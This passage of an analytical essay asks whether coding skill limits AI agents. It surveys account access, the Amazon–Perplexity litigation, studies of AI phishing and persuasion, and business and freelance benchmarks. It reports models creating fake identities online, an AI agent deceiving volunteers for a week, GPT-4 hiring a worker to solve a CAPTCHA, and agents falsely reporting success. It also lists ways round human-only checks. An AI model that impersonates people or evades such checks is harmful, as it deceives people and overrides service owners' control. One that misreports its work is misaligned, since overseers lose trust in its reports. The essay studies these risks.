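A defender of the argument about code can reply that identity checks can be evaded. Many services ask only for an email address, and people sometimes share accounts or open them under false names. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reports that during UK government tests in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol created fake identities on the live internet, although they failed to persuade real people to approve malicious code. An agent's chances of getting access therefore depend on how careful each service is. This weakens the objection, but it does not show that coding skill determines what an agent can do, since a careless service may admit a poor programmer as readily as a good one.

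A better reply is that most agents do not need their own identity. Someone who asks an agent to pay a bill already has the bank account, phone and face that the checks require. If that person logs in and lets the agent take over, the agent benefits from every check the person has passed.

Meta's agent Muse, released in September 2026, works roughly this way. According to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, Muse can fill in forms, send emails and pay with a single-use card number. Meta says that it stores users' passwords securely and that Muse can use them without seeing them. In 2025, the AI Security Institute concluded that models would face significant barriers in the financial system "without human enablers", a qualification that allows for this kind of help.

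An agent with a borrowed login can still act autonomously, because the user supplies the login in advance and need not step in again. But if a bank requires a new one-time passcode partway through the task, the agent has to wait for the user, however well it can program, unless it can also read the user's messages.

The reply shows that an agent can still act where an account is required, but not that coding skill sets the limit on what it can do. If a shop sells only to account holders, an agent that codes poorly but can use a browser and has its user's login can buy shoes there, while a superb coder without an account cannot. The difference is that a person has given the first agent permission. It may also need permission from the shop's owner, which was the issue when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity.

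### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of the site, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon said Comet did neither, and that it could not tell Comet's activity from a person's. The companies agreed that the agent was able to shop on Amazon but disagreed about whose permission it needed.

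In March 2026 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Perplexity's Comet enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a user cannot pass on the right to enter an account if the website's owner objects. The order also required Perplexity to destroy the data its agents had collected, but an appeals court suspended the order during the appeal, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

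That court, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled the order on 4 August 2026. The main law in question, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges decided that "whoever" means a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. They concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

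This conclusion depended on how the software works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the user's computer, where the Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly. At the hearing in June, however, one of the judges, Eric Tung, had compared the user to someone who gives Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

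The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the judges assessed only whether, on the evidence so far, Amazon was likely to win under the hacking laws. The result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers communicate directly with the website. Amazon can also still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them instead.

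Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). It then relied more on contracts. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message saying that the agent violated conditions they had accepted. Amazon filed a revised complaint against Perplexity the next day, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

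The case is still open. On 1 December 2026 a judge dismissed parts of the revised complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

Amazon says agents create security risks, but it also has commercial reasons to keep them out. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) points out that Amazon builds its own automated shopping tools, and that other companies' agents might take buyers to rival shops. Perplexity accuses Amazon of wanting shoppers to see its advertising, which agents ignore. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says need a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for it.

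### Permission as the limit

The defender's reply works only if someone who has already passed the identity check helps the agent. What the agent can do then depends on what that person allows, what the service's owner accepts and the law on both. None of these changes when the agent becomes a better programmer. If Perplexity moved the browser from the user's computer to its own servers, the Assistant could press the same buttons on the same pages, but the company might lose its defence under the hacking laws.

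A defender could object that this confuses ability with permission, since an agent that breaks a website's rules has still done what they forbid. The objection is right about rules that aren't technically enforced. Amazon's terms of service did not stop Comet from shopping, and a court order would have worked by threatening Perplexity, not by making the Assistant less capable.

Permission affects ability when a service enforces it by requiring, for example, an account or a valid token. If Amazon closes a customer's account, that customer's agent can no longer buy anything through it, even if the agent writes flawless code. The agent needs Amazon to reopen the account or another customer to lend one, and both are decisions for people.

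## The objection from social engineering

Social engineering means getting access, money or information by influencing people rather than their machines. When a person decides who gets access, an agent without permission may still get in by influencing that person. Phishing, the best-known form of social engineering, uses fraudulent messages to get recipients to click a link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient, using details such as their job.

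Sending a message takes one line of code, as with the offer for the used van, but persuading the recipient is much harder. Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are strong at programming, yet they failed to persuade people in the UK government tests.

Coding skill is therefore not enough for social engineering. Often it is not needed either, which counts against the ceiling claim itself.

### Judging another person

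Suppose someone pretends to be an employee and asks a company's help desk for access to an account. The impostor has to judge what the help desk worker thinks a normal request is like, what the worker wants (perhaps to be helpful) and what the worker fears, such as blame for letting in a stranger. The impostor's answers also have to be consistent with earlier ones, including any given last week. A request that might succeed late in a conversation can cause alarm if it comes first, so the impostor has to choose when to make it.

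*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much personal details help a phishing email. It asked 180 working adults in the United States to rate simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o had written for them. At the lowest of four levels of personal detail, the model was given only where the person worked. At the highest, it was also given their name, job and duties, as well as a colleague and a project the two shared.

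Each additional level made the emails only 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale. The odds that people said they would click rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Details helped when they fitted the recipient's work, but wrong or vague ones made people suspicious, as did a request that came through an unusual channel. The participants knew the emails were fake, so their answers don't show what they would do at work.

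Social engineers also get little feedback, whereas programmers usually get an error that helps them find the fault when a program fails. A suspicious recipient may delete the message or quietly warn colleagues, and the sender cannot distinguish either response from an unread message. In Francia and colleagues' study, the more personal an email was, the less likely people who did not intend to click were to report it, and the more likely they were to delete it.

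Even researchers who ask for feedback get little of it. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) invited everyone who clicked on its test emails to fill in a short survey, but only 19 people, fewer than 4% of them, completed it.

### Frauds that depend on people

In April 2025, attackers broke into the systems of the British retailer Marks and Spencer. The company's chairman, Archie Norman, told members of parliament that they first got in through "sophisticated impersonation", according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). They posed as a particular person whose details they had. Another company was also involved in the initial entry, but Norman did not say how.

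Marks and Spencer noticed the intrusion two days later and shut down many of its systems to contain it. It had to stop selling online for weeks, and estimated that the attack would reduce its profits by £300 million before insurance payments. The company had tripled its security staff to 80 over the previous two or three years.

The attack as a whole did involve software. Norman believed the people behind it worked with DragonForce, a ransomware operation. Such groups lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, and somebody has to write the programs they use. An agent carrying out the whole attack alone would need to be good at both impersonation and programming, so poor coding could still stop it after the first step. But the impersonation required no programming, and the impostor and the programmer could be different people.

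Other frauds need hardly any technical work, because the victim sends the money. In one kind of romance scam, criminals spend weeks or months gaining a person's trust online, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia. Many were trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to take part.

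In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and built their trust. The remaining 13% included managers, money launderers and all the technical staff. One survivor had heard that a copy of a fake investment website, with its source code, cost a little over $200. The gangs could buy the software cheaply but needed hundreds of people for the conversations, and their most skilled staff handled the final step, getting victims to pay.

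### Experiments with phishing emails

AI systems have improved quickly at writing phishing emails. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), GPT-4's emails did better than ordinary phishing emails but much worse than ones written with a method human experts had developed.

A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested a system that researched each recipient online and then wrote and sent a personalized email (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). They recruited 101 people at and around universities, who expected marketing emails, and divided them into four groups. The link was clicked by 12% of the control group, which received ordinary spam, 54% of those sent emails by human experts, 54% of those sent emails by the AI system, and 56% of those sent AI emails that a person could correct. The journal version, *Evaluating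 Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same figures.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind a result of 54% could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The AI system clearly did better than spam, but the experiment was too small to show that it equalled the experts. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI system wrote a different one for each person.

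Czybik and colleagues ran a far larger test on 7,741 employees at a German university as part of its security training. Their system searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what it found and wrote a personalised email. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails from the same kind of information, spending seven minutes on each. Other employees received generic emails.

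| Study | People | Comparison emails | Human experts | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| Heiding and colleagues (2024) | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 3.7–4.1% | 24.2% | 10.0% |

The click rates in the large study are probably lower partly because the university had warned its staff to expect test emails. The researchers also used small models that ran on their own computers, so their result does not show what the best models of 2026 could do.

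The personalised AI emails got nearly three times as many clicks as the generic ones, but personalisation may not explain all of this difference. Everyone who received a personalised email had public information online, while 86% of those who received a generic one had none. In small groups of people who had public information, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%.

More information about the recipient did not make the AI emails work better. People with the largest public profiles clicked only about half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details when they had more material. People with large public profiles may also be warier, although their responses to generic emails did not differ significantly from those of other recipients.

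### Persuasion in conversation

A persuader can respond to doubts in a conversation, but not within a single email. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and Gallotti, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated online with either GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, the opponent had information about the participant's background. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. It raised the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterwards by 81%, with a plausible range of 26% to 161%. An earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that GPT-4's advantage without personal information was only 21% and could be due to chance.

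Personal information mattered much less in a larger study. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models discussed political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, who rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. Personalisation increased the models' effect by 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point. This comparison isolates personalisation better than the 81% figure, which compares GPT-4 given personal information with people who had none.

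Model size had a larger effect. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, and differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

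The researchers also trained a model to predict which of several replies would change a person's opinion most. Choosing replies with this model made the freely available language models 2.3 points more persuasive. The training used 56,283 conversations in which people had reported their opinions, feedback that a social engineer usually lacks.

By 2026, AI systems were more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people across 18,978 conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and could win cash prizes. The AI systems still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Claude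 Opus 4.6 raised nearly 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did.

The AI systems had an advantage over the debaters because they could write more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human speed and length, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

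This limit matters for social engineering, because an agent that pretends to be a person cannot send 300 words every second without arousing suspicion. It would have to slow down and lose its advantage. It would then be about as persuasive as a very good human debater, which is still more than enough for many frauds.

The effects also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points at follow-up, typically ten months later. This limits lasting political influence more than fraud, because a fraud victim only has to stay convinced until they send the money.

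These participants knew they were taking part in a study about opinions, and the AI systems argued openly for a position. Gressel and colleagues tested something closer to a scam. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

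The size of the gap is very uncertain because there were so few volunteers. The two partners also recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters. Even so, the experiment shows that an AI agent could keep up a false identity for a week and get people to do as it asked. It sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, but recovered by apologising for being forgetful.

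On the phone, an agent also has to answer at once in a convincing voice. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) presents ViKing, a system that makes fraudulent calls without human help. Its developers built it mainly from existing commercial services for generating text, recognising speech and producing a voice, and tested it on volunteers. *Can You Tell It's AI* (2026), a study of how people perceive artificial voices, notes that ViKing obtained sensitive information at substantial rates. It adds that earlier research on such systems had mostly measured their success, cost and ability to evade safeguards, but not how genuine they seemed to the people they called.

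### Whether coding ability predicted the results

None of these researchers report testing whether coding ability predicted success at persuasion, but some of their results bear on it indirectly. The same model can be much more persuasive in one condition than in another, although its coding skill has not changed. For example, some AI systems lost their advantage over debaters when they had to write slowly.

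Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found another example in experiments with 19,145 people. Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information reduced the share of people it persuaded from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points above the control group. The same instruction slightly increased the effect of the three other models in that experiment.

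These results show that something other than coding skill affects persuasion, but they do not rule out that coding skill sets an upper limit. A weak programmer that persuades as well as a strong one would be better evidence against such a limit. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study comes close to providing this. With help in choosing its replies, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is almost certainly the better programmer. The model that chose the replies was also a version of GPT-4o, so a defender of the limit could say that the small model did not act alone. But that help involved judging which reply would be most convincing, not writing code.

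Chen and colleagues offer some support for a connection between persuasion and coding skill. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven models they tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a reputation as the best model for coding when it came out. They attribute the gains in persuasion to general improvements in language models. Such improvements could make a model better at both skills without either depending on the other. The study also covered only seven models from four companies, so the differences could come from how each company trains its models.

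The evidence from people is clearer. Debating champions, fundraisers and romance scammers all persuade people, and nobody selects them for their programming skill. An agent with a ready-made tool for sending messages likewise doesn't need to program to persuade people.

### What code adds to persuasion

A defender of the argument can reply that coding skill still makes a persuader far more effective. A program can research thousands of people, send each a different message and compare versions to see which works best, while a human fraudster has time for only a few targets.

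The phishing experiments support this reply. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write an email by hand, while their AI system did the same for about four cents. In Czybik and colleagues' study, the human writer got 24 clicks from nearly 12 hours of work, or about two an hour. The AI system, running on a single graphics processor, produced about 80 emails an hour. At a click rate of 10%, that is eight clicks an hour, four times as many as the human writer got. However, each AI email was less than half as likely to get a click as one written by the human.

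The expected number of successes is the number of people an agent reaches multiplied by its chance of success with each:

expected successes = people reached × chance of success per person

Code mainly increases the number of attempts an agent can make. If any one of a large group of people can give the agent what it wants, more attempts may be all it needs. Norman told the committee that about 50,000 people worked on Marks and Spencer's systems and that an attacker "has only to be lucky once". If each of them had a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling for a deception, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. An agent that can automate its attempts may then do better than a more persuasive one that cannot.

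The position is different if only one person can help the attacker, such as the director who has to approve a large payment. Repeated attempts then add little, as with the company that needs one particular supplier, because a director who has spotted one deception will be more careful about the next. Writing to thousands of other people would not help either, and one of them might warn the director.

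Testing different versions has the same limitation, because it shows which message works better on average, not which would convince this director. A researcher would also normally need about 3,800 people for each version to distinguish a message that 12% of people act on from one that 10% act on. Large campaigns also help defenders, since Czybik and colleagues note that filters become more effective once the same patterns appear in many messages.

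Automated research contributes more to the effect on a single person. About 40% of the people who explained their response to Heiding and colleagues' AI emails said the personal details had made them more trusting. But the human writer in Czybik and colleagues' study had access to the same information as the AI system and got more than twice its click rate. The writer's advantage came from choosing which facts to use and what to say about them.

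Code can also support an ongoing conversation. Gressel and colleagues had to write software that kept a record of earlier conversations and made the AI agent's replies arrive at a human pace. Without it, the agent would probably have revealed that it was an AI. But a person can remember a friend's news and wait a few minutes before replying without such software, so coding skill made up for weaknesses that human persuaders do not have.

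## The objection from work whose difficulty lies outside software

An agent with a login, an API and nobody to persuade can still fail because the work itself is hard. It may lack a fact that everyone in the company knows, or its instructions may be ambiguous. It may take months to tell whether a decision was right. Some results depend on events away from the computer, such as a delivery or a laboratory experiment.

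People who raise this objection think much office work is hard in these ways, as programming is when the hard part is deciding what to build, the kind of difficulty Brooks called essential. If they are right, coding skill is not enough for this work, though an agent may still need it.

### A fictional company in real software

Ivanov and colleagues noticed that SWE-Bench has difficult code but little business context, while tests of business rules tend to use simplified software. To test difficult code and business rules together, they set up a fictional company in Odoo, a widely used system that keeps a firm's sales, stock, purchasing, manufacturing and staff records in one database.

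In one task, one customer wants 40 office chairs within seven days on a budget of $12,000, and another wants 30 within ten days on a budget of $9,000. The agent has to supply both as cheaply as possible, keep a gross margin of at least 25% and not raise the list price. Both budgets allow $300 per chair, so each chair can cost the seller at most $225. The constraints also affect one another. If there are too few chairs in stock for both customers, the agent has to decide who gets them, and the best choice depends on how soon parts for more chairs can arrive and what they cost.

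The agent's only tool was a command line, where it wrote and ran scripts. It had the login details for the database and examples of five kinds of record, but no full documentation, so it had to explore the system first. The researchers tried two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. After each attempt, a program compared the database with the correct result and scored four things:

- whether the agent had met the task's constraints
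- whether it had found the best plan, such as the cheapest
- whether it had linked related records, such as a purchase and the sale it was for
- whether it had followed company policy.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on the first ten scenarios, which were easy tasks such as choosing the cheapest supplier or creating an invoice. The researchers then made the tasks harder, until the agent had to make five or more decisions under five or more constraints. Across 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty, its performance worsened as the number of constraints grew. At medium difficulty, its plans worked but cost more than necessary, and in the hardest scenarios they no longer met the constraints at all.

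Many of the harder scenarios would also be hard for a person without a computer, and they suit a program well. Five decisions with four options each allow 1,024 plans, which a script can compare in a fraction of a second. But the script will find the right plan only if the agent has included every rule, and the agent sometimes left rules out. It looked up margin requirements and delivery times correctly, then planned without them. When it scheduled an employee's holiday, it ignored a rule that days off had to be consecutive.

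Coding skill mattered too. GPT-5's business plans were as good as Claude's or better, but it made more mistakes in its calls to Odoo's API, which lowered all its scores. The agent could act only through scripts, so a good plan was useless until the agent could write it into the database.

Both models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do, but how they failed is more informative.

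### The American suppliers and the imaginary fridge

One task's policy was to order only from American vendors. Each supplier's record included its country, so a correct filter needed only one short condition:

`vendor.country_code == "US"`

The agent instead counted a supplier as American if its name contained "American", "Northern", "Catalyst" or one of several other words. This filter would include a Canadian firm called Northern Timber and exclude a Texan firm called Lone Star Timber.

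Ivanov and colleagues describe this as correct understanding with incorrect implementation. By the narrow definition, this is a failure of coding skill, because the agent had a clear specification and wrote a program that did not meet it. The example therefore supports the objection less than it first seems. Still, the agent wrote much more complicated code for the same system, so it could almost certainly have written the correct line. It probably failed to consider that a company's name is poor evidence of where the company is.

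The second mistake was a false assumption about where stock was kept, not an error in code. The agent had to scrap some LED boards with condensation damage. It assumed that water-damaged boards must be in a fridge, although the company kept them in the warehouse with everything else. It searched the database for stock in the fridge, found none and concluded that somebody had already thrown the boards away.

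The script did what the agent intended, so a better programmer with the same false belief would have got the same result. The empty search was a clue that the fridge did not exist, but the agent interpreted it as information about the boards.

### Why the agent thought it had succeeded

The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, poor or wrong. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback it received. If a script misspells a field name, Odoo returns an error and the agent can fix the mistake. But if a script breaks a policy that exists only in the agent's instructions, for example by ordering parts from a Canadian supplier, Odoo records the order like any other.

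They suspect that training makes this worse. In programming exercises, code that runs and passes its tests normally counts as success, so a model may learn to treat working code as the goal even when the code is only a means to something else. They did not test this explanation.

Programmers guard against silent errors with automated tests, and an agent could do the same for business rules. A test would catch a plan that broke the margin rule by oversight. It would help less with a misunderstanding, because an agent that judges nationality by name would probably write a test that also relies on names. The researchers' program caught such mistakes because it already contained the right answers.

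### A shop run by Claude

*Project Vend* had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small but real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, most of whom worked at Anthropic. It could search the web, send messages, keep notes and change prices, but it had no tool for writing programs. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work.

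Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost, and sold them at a loss. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could get one free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. After discussing the problem with one of them, it announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days.

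Avoiding these mistakes would have taken simple arithmetic and a shopkeeper's common sense, but no programming. Like the errors in Odoo, they triggered no warning, because the checkout accepts a sale whether or not it makes a profit.

### Freelance projects

A single shop with a model from early 2025 is weak evidence about office work in general. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader test, in which agents attempt projects that professional freelancers have already completed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects in areas such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An agent succeeds if human judges decide that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

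When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The models ran as coding agents that could also use a graphical interface, and they had more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for each project.

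Claude Fable 5 thus failed more than five-sixths of the projects, although it solved nearly all of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The two tests have different standards, so the gap between the scores does not measure how much of the difficulty lies outside software. Some of the difficulty was clearly in software, since 17.6% of the failures that Scale Labs analysed in 2025 involved technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. The most common problem, in 45.6% of those failures, was amateurish quality, which sometimes meant poor code but also poor pictures and 3D models.

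One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Claude Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs holding the stone did not meet a professional standard. Another project required realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model, so it submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of one based on that 3D model.

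Agents also tend to overrate their own work on these projects. The Center for AI Safety therefore added a second agent to criticise each result as a demanding client would, which improved the work. An AI judge was less successful. Although the researchers had adjusted it to match human judgements of older models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D model, which requires some of the same skills that the agents lacked.

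As with OSWorld 2.0, a time horizon would be a poor summary of these results, because agents' success rates did not fall as tasks took people longer. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art or programming tasks that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

The index leaves out much of the work that the objection is about. It excludes projects that involve physical labour, direct contact with the client or results that take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could do a whole job. Ordinary jobs also remain difficult for newer models, none of which met Epoch AI's standard for its own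 employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Hypotheses waiting for a laboratory

In science, agents can do part of a job extremely fast and leave the slowest part almost unchanged. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% say their main bottleneck has moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

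These are scientists' impressions, and the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A growing backlog is not a sign that AI has failed, since it may mean that scientists now have ideas faster than they can test them.

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman reasons about research much as Brooks did about programmers' time. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by only 4.95%. Blekhman's example of a real gain is Capable, a start-up that says it can go from drug design to experimental data within 24 hours. AI designs the drugs, but the company also built facilities to make them quickly and test them on cells and mice.

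Checking AI's output also takes time. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking, according to Codreanu, whom Hall interviewed. How long a check takes depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to test a prediction about what a protein does, somebody has to make the protein and try it in a living system. This may help explain why AI has solved major problems in mathematics but has not sped up drug discovery to a similar degree.

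Scientists may also need to correct an agent's reading of a question before it can answer. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) retells a case from the journal *Nature*. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student in Massachusetts, asked Google's Co-Scientist, a system that generates hypotheses, for ways to attack MYC, a protein whose activity is uncontrolled in most cancers. Pertl and a colleague first spent nearly an hour correcting the system's reading of the question. It had mistaken certain protein clusters for the drug, when they were the target, and had assumed that the clusters always activate genes, although some suppress them.

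Co-Scientist then read more than 700 papers overnight, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, which was unlike anything the laboratory had considered. Without the corrections, all 108 would have addressed a problem that did not exist. Weeks later, Pertl repeated the request but required the research to fit the time and budget of a doctorate, and the system found no workable hypothesis.

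### The reply that digitising the work makes it a software problem

Someone who thinks coding skill is enough can answer that these difficulties are temporary, and that much of the work that seems hard for reasons outside software is hard only because nobody has written the software yet. Once somebody records a fact that only the staff knew, it becomes a field in a database. Once somebody writes a policy into the software, a breach produces an error message that an agent can handle like any other. For example, the fictional company could have set Odoo to reject every order from a supplier outside the United States.

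Claudius's shop is a good test of this reply, because its owners later digitised much of what it had lacked. According to Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had a system for tracking customers, suppliers and orders. It could also create payment links, which let it collect the money before ordering anything. Its instructions now required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer.

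The shop did much better, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The reply applies particularly well to the metal cubes, since Claudius had needed a record of what each cube cost to avoid selling them at a loss. But nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the records, because Anthropic also switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and its staff grew tired of asking for discounts.

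Other problems persisted. An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. Claudius was willing, and so was Seymour Cash, a second AI agent that Anthropic had added as its manager. Another employee then told them that an American law from 1958, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. Claudius could have searched the web for the law, but it did not recognise that the offer raised a legal question. A programmer could add a check for onion contracts in a few minutes, but only after learning that one was needed.

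When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the wage was well below California's legal minimum. During a vote on a name for the manager, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim that a whole part of the company had voted the same way. A database would not have helped with the vote, because Claudius would have entered the false number.

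The shop had a digital rule that its manager, Seymour Cash, had to approve all financial decisions. Yet Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The software could make Claudius ask for approval, but the manager still had to judge whether to give it, and it ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

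People also still had to deliver the goods and fill the shelves. Automating this work would take robots as well as digital records. Laboratories face a similar problem on a larger scale. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that the experiments scientists can automate are still mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

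The reply is therefore right about the cubes, but the improvement did not come from Claudius's coding skill. Anthropic and Andon Labs watched the shop lose money, worked out which facts and procedures were missing, and supplied them. An agent that could do this for itself would gain much more from coding, because it could build each missing record or check as soon as it noticed the need. Ivanov and colleagues point out that such safeguards each deal with one kind of failure, so the agent would have to keep noticing new kinds of failure, including those that produce no error message.

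## Whether a strong programmer can get past a step meant for humans

CAPTCHAs, identity checks and required approvals are human-only steps, which the owner of a service intends only a person to complete. Objections based on these steps assume that an agent has to complete them itself. Defenders of the argument about code reject this assumption because they think a good enough programmer can nearly always reach the same result another way. In their view, a human-only step may delay an agent but does not limit what it can do.

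Two hacking exercises that went wrong in 2026 came close to testing this reply. In both, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 spent many hours on the live internet trying, without help, to get past steps meant for humans. It succeeded in one exercise and failed in the other.

### Ways around a human-only step

An agent that cannot complete a step itself can build a tool to do it. Researchers trained a small model on CAPTCHAs, and it scored higher than the best general-purpose model in their test. An agent can also look for another route. If one shop requires a phone number, another may sell the same shoes to anyone with an email address. Failing that, the agent can pay a person to complete the step, since checks for a human usually don't identify who sent that person.

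An agent with many separate routes past a step meant for humans has good odds of getting through, because only one route needs to work. Searching for routes takes little effort with code, and a program can keep trying all night.

Different routes past a step meant for humans often share a requirement. If they all need a phone number, and the agent has a 20% chance of getting one, its overall chance cannot be higher than 20%, even if it finds a hundred such routes. A tool doesn't help either, because it can replace an ability but not a phone line or a passport.

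### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The idea of an agent paying a person became widely known through a test of GPT-4, which OpenAI described when it released the model in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether the model could gain resources and act without help. In one exercise, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA.

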